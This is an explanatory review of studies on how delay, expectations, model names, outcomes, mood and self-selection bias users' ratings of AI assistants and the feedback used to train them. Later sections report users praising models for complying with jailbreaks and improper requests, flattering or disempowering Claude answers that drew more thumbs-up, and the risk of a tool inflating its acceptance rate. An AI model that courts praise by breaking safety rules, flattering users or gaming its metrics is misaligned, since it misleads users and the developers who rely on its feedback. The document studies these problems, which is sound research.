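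## Controlled experiments on how delay, expectation, outcome and mood change ratings

To measure whether an outside cause raises or lowers ratings, and by how much, an experimenter can keep the assistant the same, randomly give some people a longer wait or a more flattering description of it, and compare their ratings with everyone else's. Many of these experiments report the result as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

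### Waiting for a written answer

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied 240 American adults who already used AI assistants. Each completed three tasks with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window built by the researchers. The software held back the first word of every answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then released the text at the same speed for everyone. Each person had the same delay throughout. About half the participants had creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the rest had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend considering a career change. Participants rated the answers once, at the end, on seven-point scales.

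The delay was like time in a queue, unrelated to the length or difficulty of the answer, but it still changed how people judged the answers. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after waits of 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. The difference between the shortest wait and either longer one is a d of about 0.3, calculated from the reported averages and spreads. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, while the 20-second group did not differ clearly from either of the others. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, trustworthiness or grasp of the task. The pattern was similar for creation and advice.

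The evidence that delay affects ratings is stronger for thoughtfulness than for usefulness, though neither result is overwhelming. Tan and colleagues tested seven qualities, which makes a chance finding more likely. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if delay had no effect, and a strict correction for the number of tests multiplies each one by seven. This raises the p-value for thoughtfulness from 0.007 to 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the one for usefulness from 0.028 to about 0.2. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 per cent longer than assigned. That rule allows an overrun of 4 seconds in the longest condition but only 0.4 seconds in the shortest, so it may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

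The answers also differed in wording, because participants wrote their own prompts. Some people who noticed the delay reported putting more into each prompt to avoid another wait. Fuller prompts can produce better answers, so part of the higher rating may have been deserved. This effect was probably small, since only 12 people described such a change and the number of prompts did not vary significantly with the delay.

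Participants' explanations suggest why a wait can help. About 27 per cent noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 66 per cent at 9 seconds and 82 per cent at 20 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed one, 45 per cent said it made little or no difference, 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, 14 per cent suspected a technical fault, and 7 per cent found it frustrating or disruptive. Psychologists call the habit of judging work by how much effort seems to have gone into it the *effort heuristic*. The habit misled people here because the software was only holding back text.

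Delay affected participants' opinions of the answers more than their use of them. Nine in ten participants copied some of the AI's text at least once, and Tan and colleagues found no significant effect of delay on copying, pasting or starting a new chat. A developer who trained on copying data might therefore have missed the effect of delay seen in the ratings. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on behaviour.

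### Waiting for a spoken reply

Waiting had the opposite effect in an experiment with spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people from a university talked in virtual reality to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. A language model wrote the characters' lines and a speech program read them aloud. Each participant experienced reply delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds, and the researchers varied which characters were slow from one participant to the next.

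Longer delays lowered ratings of competence, engagement and general impression, as well as willingness to talk to the character again. Delay accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in competence ratings and 7.4 per cent of the variation in willingness to talk again, measured as *partial eta squared*, which sets aside variation due to the other experimental factors. The figure was 42 per cent for ratings of whether the character had replied quickly, so people clearly noticed the difference. When no gesture or sound filled the silence, competence ratings and willingness to talk again differed significantly between the shortest and longest delays, but not between neighbouring ones.

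After the session, participants picked the characters they liked most and least. If speed had made no difference, each delay would have received about 18 of the 54 votes in each column.

| Delay before reply | Chosen as most liked | Chosen as least liked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

The competence rating is harder to interpret than the votes. Participants agreed or disagreed that the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a slow character is almost by definition less interactive. Some of the fall in the rating may therefore reflect the character's slowness rather than lower perceived competence.

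People's expectations of each medium are a likelier explanation for the difference in direction than the length of the waits. Length alone can't explain it, because the ranges overlap. Written answers were rated more thoughtful after 9 seconds than after 2, while speaking characters were rated less favourably after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. As Maslych and colleagues note, people in conversation usually reply in under a second, and a silence of more than four seconds can signal that communication has broken down. Users of a text assistant are used to a pause before a long answer, and a person would also take time to think about a slogan or a career decision.

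The experiments also asked about different things, Tan and colleagues about the answers and Maslych and colleagues about the character. A user might think a slow answer more thoughtful and still not want to wait for the next one. Participants may also have rated the slow characters lower because they had just met faster ones, whereas each participant in the text experiment experienced only one speed. Because the two experiments differed in medium, task, question and design, they can't show which of these matters most.

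In a virtual reality experiment, some characters filled the silence before replying by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see". This made the reply seem quicker at the two longer delays, but it did not significantly raise ratings of the characters' competence at any given delay.

A developer therefore can't correct ratings by adding back a fixed number of points for every second of waiting, because waiting raises ratings for some products and lowers them for others. The problem is worst when a company compares a quick model with one that reasons for longer before it answers. The slower model may write better answers, but users may also rate it higher because of the pause. Randomly assigning users to the two models would correctly measure the combined effect of the writing and the wait. To separate them, the company would also have to delay some of the quick model's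 answers.

### What people hear about a system before they use it

In medicine, a *placebo* is a treatment with no active ingredient that helps because the patient expects it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, looked for a similar effect with AI. They asked people to unscramble words and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them. In one version, the AI supposedly read stress from the user's face and heart rate through a webcam. No AI was present, and the puzzles did not adapt to anyone.

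In their second experiment, 75 people, after exclusions from the 100 recruited, solved puzzles both with the supposed webcam AI and without it. They expected to do better with the AI, and afterwards they still rated their performance with it higher. The effect size, *r*, was 0.64 before the puzzles and 0.45 after them, where 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Actual performance was almost the same, at 61.2 per cent of puzzles solved with the pretended AI and 60.8 per cent without. In the first experiment, where 255 people each heard only one story about their own group, the webcam story had no significant effect. A simpler story, about an AI that reacted to errors, did raise ratings, with an *r* of 0.24 before and 0.17 after. Participants rated their own performance, so the experiments show that belief in AI help can outlast experience, but not how that belief would change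 a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of an answer.

Lowering people's expectations of an AI seems harder than raising them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance, though there was again no AI. Expectations stayed high under both descriptions, and a second study confirmed that the negative description did not lower them.

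Higher expectations don't always carry over into later ratings. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, May 2026) describes a test in which 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse. For some rounds, the researchers told them that machine learning was smoothing the cursor's movements or adapting them to signals from the body. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. After use, perceived workload and usability did not differ significantly, although several students told an interviewer that the "AI" mouse felt smoother.

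That null result is tentative because the researchers chose a sample size to detect medium effects and could easily have missed small ones. Usability also fell from 83 to 73 points out of 100 in the body-signal condition, a drop that was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Students in that condition had to rest their free hand on a sensor, which could itself have been a nuisance. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that familiarity kept expectations from changing the later ratings, since everyone knows how a mouse should feel. If they are right, expectations should influence ratings more when users can't easily check an answer's quality.

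MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues in which 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about them, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Of the people told that the chatbot cared, 88 per cent believed it was empathetic, compared with 44 per cent of those told it would try to deceive them. The group told that it cared also rated its advice more highly. The effects were larger with GPT-3, so the chatbot's capabilities mattered too.

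The description also changed the conversations. People who thought the AI cared wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly. Something outside the response can therefore change the response itself, because a language model writes to suit its prompt. Subtracting an average "expectation bonus" from the ratings would remove some of the credit for answers that really were more supportive. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports a related experiment on how people describe chatbots, in which people were more likely to cooperate with a bot they had perceived as warm before using it.

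### The same model under another name

The experiment most like a product launch is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026). Each of the 162 participants read a landing page that gave the name, release year and capability scores of a model from either OpenAI's GPT family or Anthropic's Claude family. The page described either the model they would actually use or a stronger or weaker one. For example, someone could read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5, or the reverse. Participants created an image, wrote a message to a recruiter and invented humorous acronyms.

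Before starting the three tasks, people who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who had read about a weaker one rated it at 4.79 (d = 0.66). On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96 (d = 0.43). After the tasks, ratings had fallen in the oversold group and risen in the undersold group. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not fully close.

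People in the undersold group tended to have stronger models, since the weakest model in a family can't be undersold, so their ratings might have risen simply because the models were good. Morabito and colleagues therefore adjusted for the model each person actually used, and ratings still moved further the more misleading the description had been. The paper describes the first questionnaire as coming before the landing page, but analyzes the answers as a reaction to that page. This is probably a wording error. If the questionnaire did come first, the page could not have caused the initial gap.

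Morabito and colleagues found that the quality of the finished work did not significantly predict how much participants' impressions of the model rose or fell. The standardized coefficients were −0.01 for perceived usefulness and 0.11 for perceived intelligence. Whether the model had met expectations predicted both changes far better (0.47 and 0.50), as did participants' confidence in their own ability to do the tasks (0.47 and 0.36). The researchers conclude that user ratings reflect how well expectations are managed at least as much as they reflect the model.

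That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Another language model, GPT-5, scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with human judgements at only 0.30, about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Noise in this measure pulls any estimated link with quality towards zero. Expectations and impressions are both self-reports from the same session, and a person in a generous mood may give high marks on both. The analysis also explains changes in ratings rather than their level, so users might rate better models higher throughout even if the quality of one session's work did little to shift their opinion.

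Labels also affected behaviour. In the acronym task, people who thought they had a strong model sent shorter messages and more of them. Their submissions also stayed closer to the model's words, averaging 0.32 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the undersold group. A developer who counts accepted text as implicit feedback would have seen more acceptance when the label was more impressive, although the label had no significant effect on the quality of the work.

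High expectations can also lower a product's ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers showed players good or bad ratings of a video game before they tried it. Good advance ratings could raise players' own ratings if the game lived up to them, but made players harsher if it didn't. A grand announcement may therefore bring an assistant extra thumbs-up at first and extra thumbs-down later, from the same users and for answers of the same quality. Morabito and colleagues recommend that evaluations either hide a model's identity or measure users' expectations so that analysts can account for them.

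### Success and failure

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when chance determined the result. In the classic experiments, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles, gave participants the facts that the decision-maker had known, and varied only the outcome. A decision to operate on a patient, for instance, could end in recovery or death. Participants rated the same thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the bias again in a preregistered replication, meaning that they had fixed the methods in advance.

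These studies concern human judgement in general. Participants in the experiments already had the facts available to the decision-maker, so the outcome gave them no further information about the decision. But when a user runs an assistant's code and it crashes, the crash is evidence about the code. Users are wrong to weigh outcomes only to the extent that they blame the assistant for something it neither caused nor could have foreseen.

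*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) came closer to that situation with an AI adviser. It reanalysed two experiments in which people searched a series of buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and recommended whether to wear protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear meant death in the game, but putting it on took time. The researchers had scripted the robot's advice, including its mistakes, so people who worked with the same version got different results only because they chose differently when to follow it.

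People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, meaning more concerned for their welfare. The analysis adjusted for the version of the robot and how often each person took its advice. In the first experiment, with 199 people, each additional correct choice out of 24 was associated with a rating 0.126 points higher on the seven-point scale. In the second, with 159 people and 45 choices, the difference was 0.1 points per correct choice. The associations with ratings of the robot's ability and integrity were weaker and less consistent.

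Nobody assigned the outcomes at random, so something else could explain the finding. For example, people who paid closer attention to the robot's explanations might both choose better and like it more. How often people followed advice is also closely related to how often they chose correctly, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is correlational and offer several explanations, including that people would rather blame the robot than themselves. A better test would keep the assistant's answer the same and randomly assign whether the user's task succeeds.

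Even then, a test with a single answer would miss the danger in the flight-booking case. An experiment would have to vary both the outcome and the answer to find out whether failure changes which answer people prefer.

### Mood

Gurney and colleagues suspect that participants' feelings about success or failure affected their ratings of the robot. The idea that mood affects unrelated judgements goes back to Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983). In one experiment, people who had just recalled a happy event reported greater life satisfaction than people who had recalled a sad one. In another, people telephoned on sunny days reported greater life satisfaction than people telephoned on rainy days, but the difference largely vanished when the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore argued that people normally treat their mood as information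 about their lives, and stop doing so once they notice another cause for the mood.

The weather result became famous, but later research has given it only patchy support. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) compared weather records with survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. *Subjective Wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016) found that day-to-day weather did affect answers in an Australian survey. Such surveys test the effect of mood only indirectly, since a sunny day may not improve everyone's mood. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2017) tested it more directly, in nine studies with larger samples than the original, and found mostly small and inconsistent effects.

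All of this research asked people about their lives, and life satisfaction may be a poor guide to chatbot ratings. Life satisfaction is vague, so mood should affect the answer a lot, while a chatbot's answer gives people something definite to judge. But rating an answer takes only a second, and a user who has just struggled with a broken program may not consider where their irritation came from. Gurney and colleagues propose an experiment in which everyone achieves similar results and the researchers then put people in different moods before asking for ratings, which would measure the effect of mood directly.

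A small effect of mood would usually matter less for training than an equally small effect of a model's name, because mood is mostly independent noise and the name is a confounder.

### From laboratory scales to thumbs

Most of these experiments report differences in points on a scale, whereas products collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. To convert roughly between the two, suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve and a user clicks thumbs-up whenever it exceeds some threshold. If 70 per cent of ratings are normally thumbs-up, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations (d = 0.3), like the effect of delay on thoughtfulness, would raise the share to about 80 per cent. A shift of 0.66, like the initial effect of the model's name, would raise it to 88 per cent. If 95 per cent are already thumbs-up, a shift of 0.3 would add only about two percentage points.

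Ten points would be enough to hide a real improvement between two versions of an assistant, or to look like one. The calculation probably gives an upper limit, though, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects many things besides thoughtfulness, and the effect of a name shrinks with use. People in these experiments also rated whole sessions, so the effect on ratings of single answers could be larger or smaller.

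A more serious difficulty is that the experimenters asked every participant for a rating, while most users of a real assistant never give one. For those users, delay could change who clicks as well as what they think. Suppose 1,000 users get a quick answer and 20 of them are annoyed about something. If one in five annoyed users clicks thumbs-down and one in a hundred of the others clicks thumbs-up, the log will contain 4 thumbs-down and about 10 thumbs-up. Now suppose a longer wait annoys 70 users and makes the other 930 think more highly of the answer, but doesn't make them more likely to click. The log will contain 14 thumbs-down and about 9 thumbs-up, so the share of thumbs-up falls from roughly 70 to 40 per cent, even though the average opinion may have risen.

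The numbers are invented, but both groups appeared in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. Many participants took a long wait as a sign of deliberation, and a few found it frustrating. The participants were also paid, had no real deadline and could not switch to a rival product, all of which would make waiting easier to bear. In live search engines, where people expect immediate results, delay has generally hurt products.

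## What logs of deployed assistants show about who rates and when

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports how often programmers at Google rated answers from Cider Chat, an AI coding assistant in their editing software. The study took a random sample of 372 programmers who had each sent more than ten requests between March and May 2025. Over nine weeks, they sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. Every answer had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and the programmers clicked one about 200 times, or for 0.6 per cent of answers.

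The clicks came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the programmers never rated anything. Such sparse ratings make small improvements hard to detect. A developer comparing two versions with thumbs-up rates of 70 and 73 per cent needs about 3,500 ratings of each to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. At the rate Cider Chat's users rated answers, collecting that many would take nearly 600,000 answers from each version, and the ratings would still come only from the minority who click.

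Nam and colleagues attribute the sparsity to users' reluctance to interrupt their work. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of verifying an answer. They then had 20 people use both ChatGPT and a modified interface designed to lower the barriers. People gave more feedback, and more useful feedback, with the modified interface. Changing the interface can therefore change what a log contains even if the answers stay the same.

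### Feedback in the next message

Users who ignore the rating buttons may still react to an answer in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to grade the tone of each follow-up message on a five-point scale, and they treated the grade as a rating of the previous answer. About 7 per cent of all messages were negative and 1 per cent positive, which gave them a signal for 8 per cent of messages, 13 times as many as the buttons did.

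Programmers often paste error messages into the chat, and at first the model tended to read these as anger, which affected the grades. The researchers added a second step that separated the programmer's own words from the pasted text and graded only the former. Any irritation that the error caused can still affect the grades.

The grades measured tone reasonably accurately, matching the labels of two human readers 75 per cent of the time overall, 85 per cent for negative messages and 69 per cent for positive ones. Only 32 messages had both a clear tone and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the tone and the rating tended to agree. Programmers who wrote more positively in one four-week period were slightly more likely to be using the tool in the next (correlation 0.15). Nam and colleagues caution that personality and stress also affect tone, so a programmer's irritability may be mistaken for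 a sign of a bad assistant.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback because they counted more kinds of message as feedback. They studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare models, so many of its users are testing an assistant rather than doing a task of their own. The researchers read 108 conversations and marked each follow-up message as praise, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for something the answer had left out.

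| User's message | LMSYS: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These shares don't contradict the 8 per cent from Cider Chat, because the share depends on how feedback is defined. A user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is giving negative feedback by Liu and colleagues' definition, even though the tone is neutral. The LMSYS figures are also high because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. Sharma and colleagues quote a third count, from a dataset called WildFeedback, in which fewer than 4 per cent of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback.

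Praise was rare in both collections, and complaints were common late in a conversation. One likely reason is that satisfied users leave, so someone still writing a fifth message is more likely to have a problem that the first four didn't solve. Cider Chat shows a similar pattern, with conversations averaging about ten turns when the tone was negative, six when positive and four when neutral. Nam and colleagues also point out that users have more to gain from complaining than from giving thanks, since a complaint may bring a better answer.

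Praise is more common in some other settings. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study in which an automated classifier judged good interactions with ChatGPT to be more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025, whereas negative messages outnumbered positive ones seven to one in Cider Chat. Programmers at work may be harder to please than the general public. The classifiers also differ, and the evidence for the ChatGPT one is weaker because human annotators in that study barely agreed about the quality of interactions, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.13, compared with 0.72 for the two readers of the Cider Chat messages. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

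### What users praise

Liu and colleagues examined what a developer would reward by reinforcing answers that drew praise. They used a language model to find feedback on a larger scale, then sampled 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each collection. An automated tool scored the prompts that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. When the researchers read these prompts, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests.

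In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, meaning they were the most specific and demanding, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to well-defined requests. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise had the lowest average quality. Many were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A reward model trained on this praise could predict those users' reactions correctly and still train the assistant to break its safety rules.

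Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of responses in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so most complaints concerned answers that the model did give. The differences in toxicity were small, however, and the automatic detection of feedback was poor. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled in full by hand, about four in ten of the messages that the language model flagged were not feedback, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the messages that were.

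### Why training on complaints gave mixed results

Liu and colleagues then trained small language models on the feedback they had detected this way. One method, KTO, used praise and complaints as labels. For the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to users' prompts, and the small models learned to imitate them. One version gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint about the original answer, and another didn't.

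The results below are for Vicuna-7B, an open model, trained on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
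| New answers to prompts that led to complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to the same kind of prompts, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Reading the complaint helped most on the short questions and hurt results on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess at unstated wishes, which is a disadvantage when a request already spells everything out. The second model they trained, Mistral-7B, also did worse on WildBench when GPT-4o-mini had read the complaints.

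Another comparison raises doubts about the grading. On the LMSYS data, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare answers written with the user's complaint taken into account against answers written without it. The model preferred the answer that used the complaint in only 19 per cent of cases when it was given just the original prompt, and in 48 per cent, still no better than even, when it was also given the complaint. If a user asks for a plot and then complains that an axis has no label, a judge who never sees the complaint has little reason to reward the label.

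### A test with planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest and that automated judges fail to notice the benefit. They planted errors in answers themselves so that they would know what was wrong with each one. They started with 500 difficult questions, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and answers by OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four damaged versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One version swapped a cause with its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users.

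Gemini also wrote feedback that a user might give about each error, at three levels of detail. A model then tried to improve the damaged answer with or without this feedback. A stronger model, which was told what the error was, checked whether it had been fixed. The table gives the percentage of errors that a large model and a small model each fixed.

| Feedback given to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
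|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The two middle rows are each based on 400 damaged answers. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for the small model, 42.7 per cent without feedback and 77.9 per cent with full feedback, but the gain is similar. Feedback helped a little even in the second row, where it was closest to a thumbs-down, which shows the model that the user objects but not to what.

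Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Without reading the complaint, the large model resolved 70 per cent of them and the small model 26 per cent; after reading it, they resolved 89 and 53 per cent. The researchers had first used a model to discard complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned wanting a vegan one. This filter kept 48 per cent of complaints. About half of the complaints in ordinary logs may therefore be useful for the user who made them but misleading if applied to everyone.

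The researchers next had the judge compare pairs of revised answers without telling it what the error was. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 81 per cent of the time for the small model, but only 55 per cent for the large model. On real complaints the figures were 54 and 34 per cent. The same judge had almost always preferred an original answer to its damaged copy, where the planted error was the only difference. It seems to have missed the error more often when the answers also differed in other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that it favoured changes of style.

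This is a good reply to the claim that feedback is mostly noise, and it may explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results. It doesn't explain why answers written with the complaint still failed to win when the reward model was shown the complaint too. The planted-error test also favors feedback, because the model that damaged the answer wrote the complaint and so always complained about a real fault. With real complaints, the judge checked whether the revision did what the user asked, so a revision that followed a mistaken complaint would count as a success. The judge's verdicts agreed well with a human's on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). No model was trained in these tests. The paper's title also overstates the result, since the large model fixed most of the planted errors without any feedback.

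None of the planted complaints had a cause outside the response. If a user complains because a server was slow, the response may need no fixing. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) offers a way to screen for such cases by asking whether feedback concerns the response, helps diagnose a fault, is specific and can be acted on. A language model rates the response before it sees the user's reaction, so the reaction can't influence that rating. The screen would catch "the site is slow today" but not a bare "wrong" from a user who is actually annoyed by the wait.

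### The hour and the programmer

GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, provides older but more direct evidence that something other than the response affects user feedback. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) measured how often users accepted Copilot's suggestions over four weeks in early 2022, during which the model did not change. Users in the United States accepted 23.5 per cent of suggestions at weekends, 23 per cent on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2 per cent during working hours.

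Acceptance might vary with the time of day because people accept more suggestions when they are relaxed, or because different people code at different times. The log identified users, so a regression could compare these explanations. It used the hour, how closely each user generally kept to working hours, and how usual that time was for the user to predict acceptance. The hour itself made a difference of only 0.1 percentage points, which was not significant. Acceptance differed by 3.6 points between the users who kept least and most to working hours. Users also accepted up to 1.9 points more at their usual times, so people who normally coded in office hours accepted fewer suggestions when they worked late.

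A company that tested one version of Copilot at weekends and another on weekdays could therefore have mistaken a difference in users for a difference in quality. Ziegler and colleagues could not tell why people accept suggestions less often at unusual times. Someone who opens the editor at midnight may be dealing with an emergency, but the log doesn't record the reason.

The researchers also emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 replies to usage data. Those who replied had a slightly higher acceptance rate than users in general. Their acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with how productive they felt, which was weak but the strongest of any usage measure tested. Ziegler and colleagues warn against training a tool to raise its acceptance rate, because it could do so by splitting each suggestion in half and collecting two acceptances for the same code.

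### Thumbs-up for conversations that may do harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, contains the largest published analysis of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. Examples include the assistant confirming a user's theory of persecution, calling a partner "toxic", and writing a complete message for the user to send to a former partner. A language model classified the conversations by severity.

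The analysis covered 563,612 user-rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. The response, the topic or the user might explain the difference. If the response caused it, removing the effect of outside causes from the ratings would not fix the problem.

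Topic could produce such a link between disempowerment potential and higher ratings. A chart that Anthropic published with the study puts the rate of disempowerment potential at about 9.5 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and close to zero in software development. Ratings also vary by topic. In the ChatGPT study that eDiscovery Today summarises, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by seven to one (88 per cent good) when people were expressing themselves and by about two to one (67 per cent good) in technical help. Suppose that nine in ten of the conversations flagged for disempowerment were personal and one in ten technical, while ratings overall were split evenly between the two topics. The flagged conversations would then be 85 per cent good, compared with an average of 77 per cent, even if the flagged behaviour itself did nothing to raise ratings.

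Sharma and colleagues considered adjusting for topic and found the same pattern in every domain, though they published only the combined result. Broad topic alone therefore can't explain the pattern.

Differences between users are harder to rule out as an explanation. Within a single topic, one person asks "am I wrong?" and hopes to hear no, while another asks for both sides of the argument. The first is more likely to receive uncritical agreement, but may also be more attached to the assistant and readier to click thumbs-up, and might have given a balanced answer a thumbs-up too. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ratings of alternative answers. They also did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not compare each user with themselves, as the Copilot researchers did. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so the user may have been reacting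 to something other than the flagged behaviour.

The study came closest to comparing ratings of answers to the same prompt when it used a preference model in place of users. The researchers generated 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked those that scored highest with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking answers this way did not change the share of disempowering ones much. Topic and user could not affect this comparison, so the result fits the idea that the link between thumbs ratings and disempowering answers comes partly from who is asking and about what. The evidence is indirect, because a preference model trained for honesty may not score answers as users would. The model that graded the answers for disempowerment was also inconsistent.

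Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. The definition partly guarantees this result, because the classifier counted an action as disempowering only if the user expressed regret or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The low ratings therefore don't necessarily show that users change their minds once they see the consequences. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs kept above-average ratings, but this measure also overlaps with the rating, since the signs of a false belief included approving remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

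### Different causes, the same log

Sharma and colleagues warn that users who rate conversations are self-selected, and that they probably rate very good and very bad conversations disproportionately often. This selection matters most when interpreting changes over time. The thumbs-up share rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in July 2025. Better models could explain the rise, but so could a change in what people rate, because the share of rated conversations about software fell over the period and users of a more capable model have fewer basic failures to report.

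The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down rose from 2.7 to 5.1. That could also have happened if nobody's opinion had changed but dissatisfied users had become about half as likely to click.

Correlations between trends can't settle the matter either. Sharma and colleagues found that in months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of rated conversations had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. But over the period, disempowerment potential rose, mental health's share of the ratings grew, and software's share shrank. Steady trends like these would be strongly correlated even if they didn't influence each other. The researchers add that the correlation could be positive in some domains even if users disliked disempowering answers in all of them.

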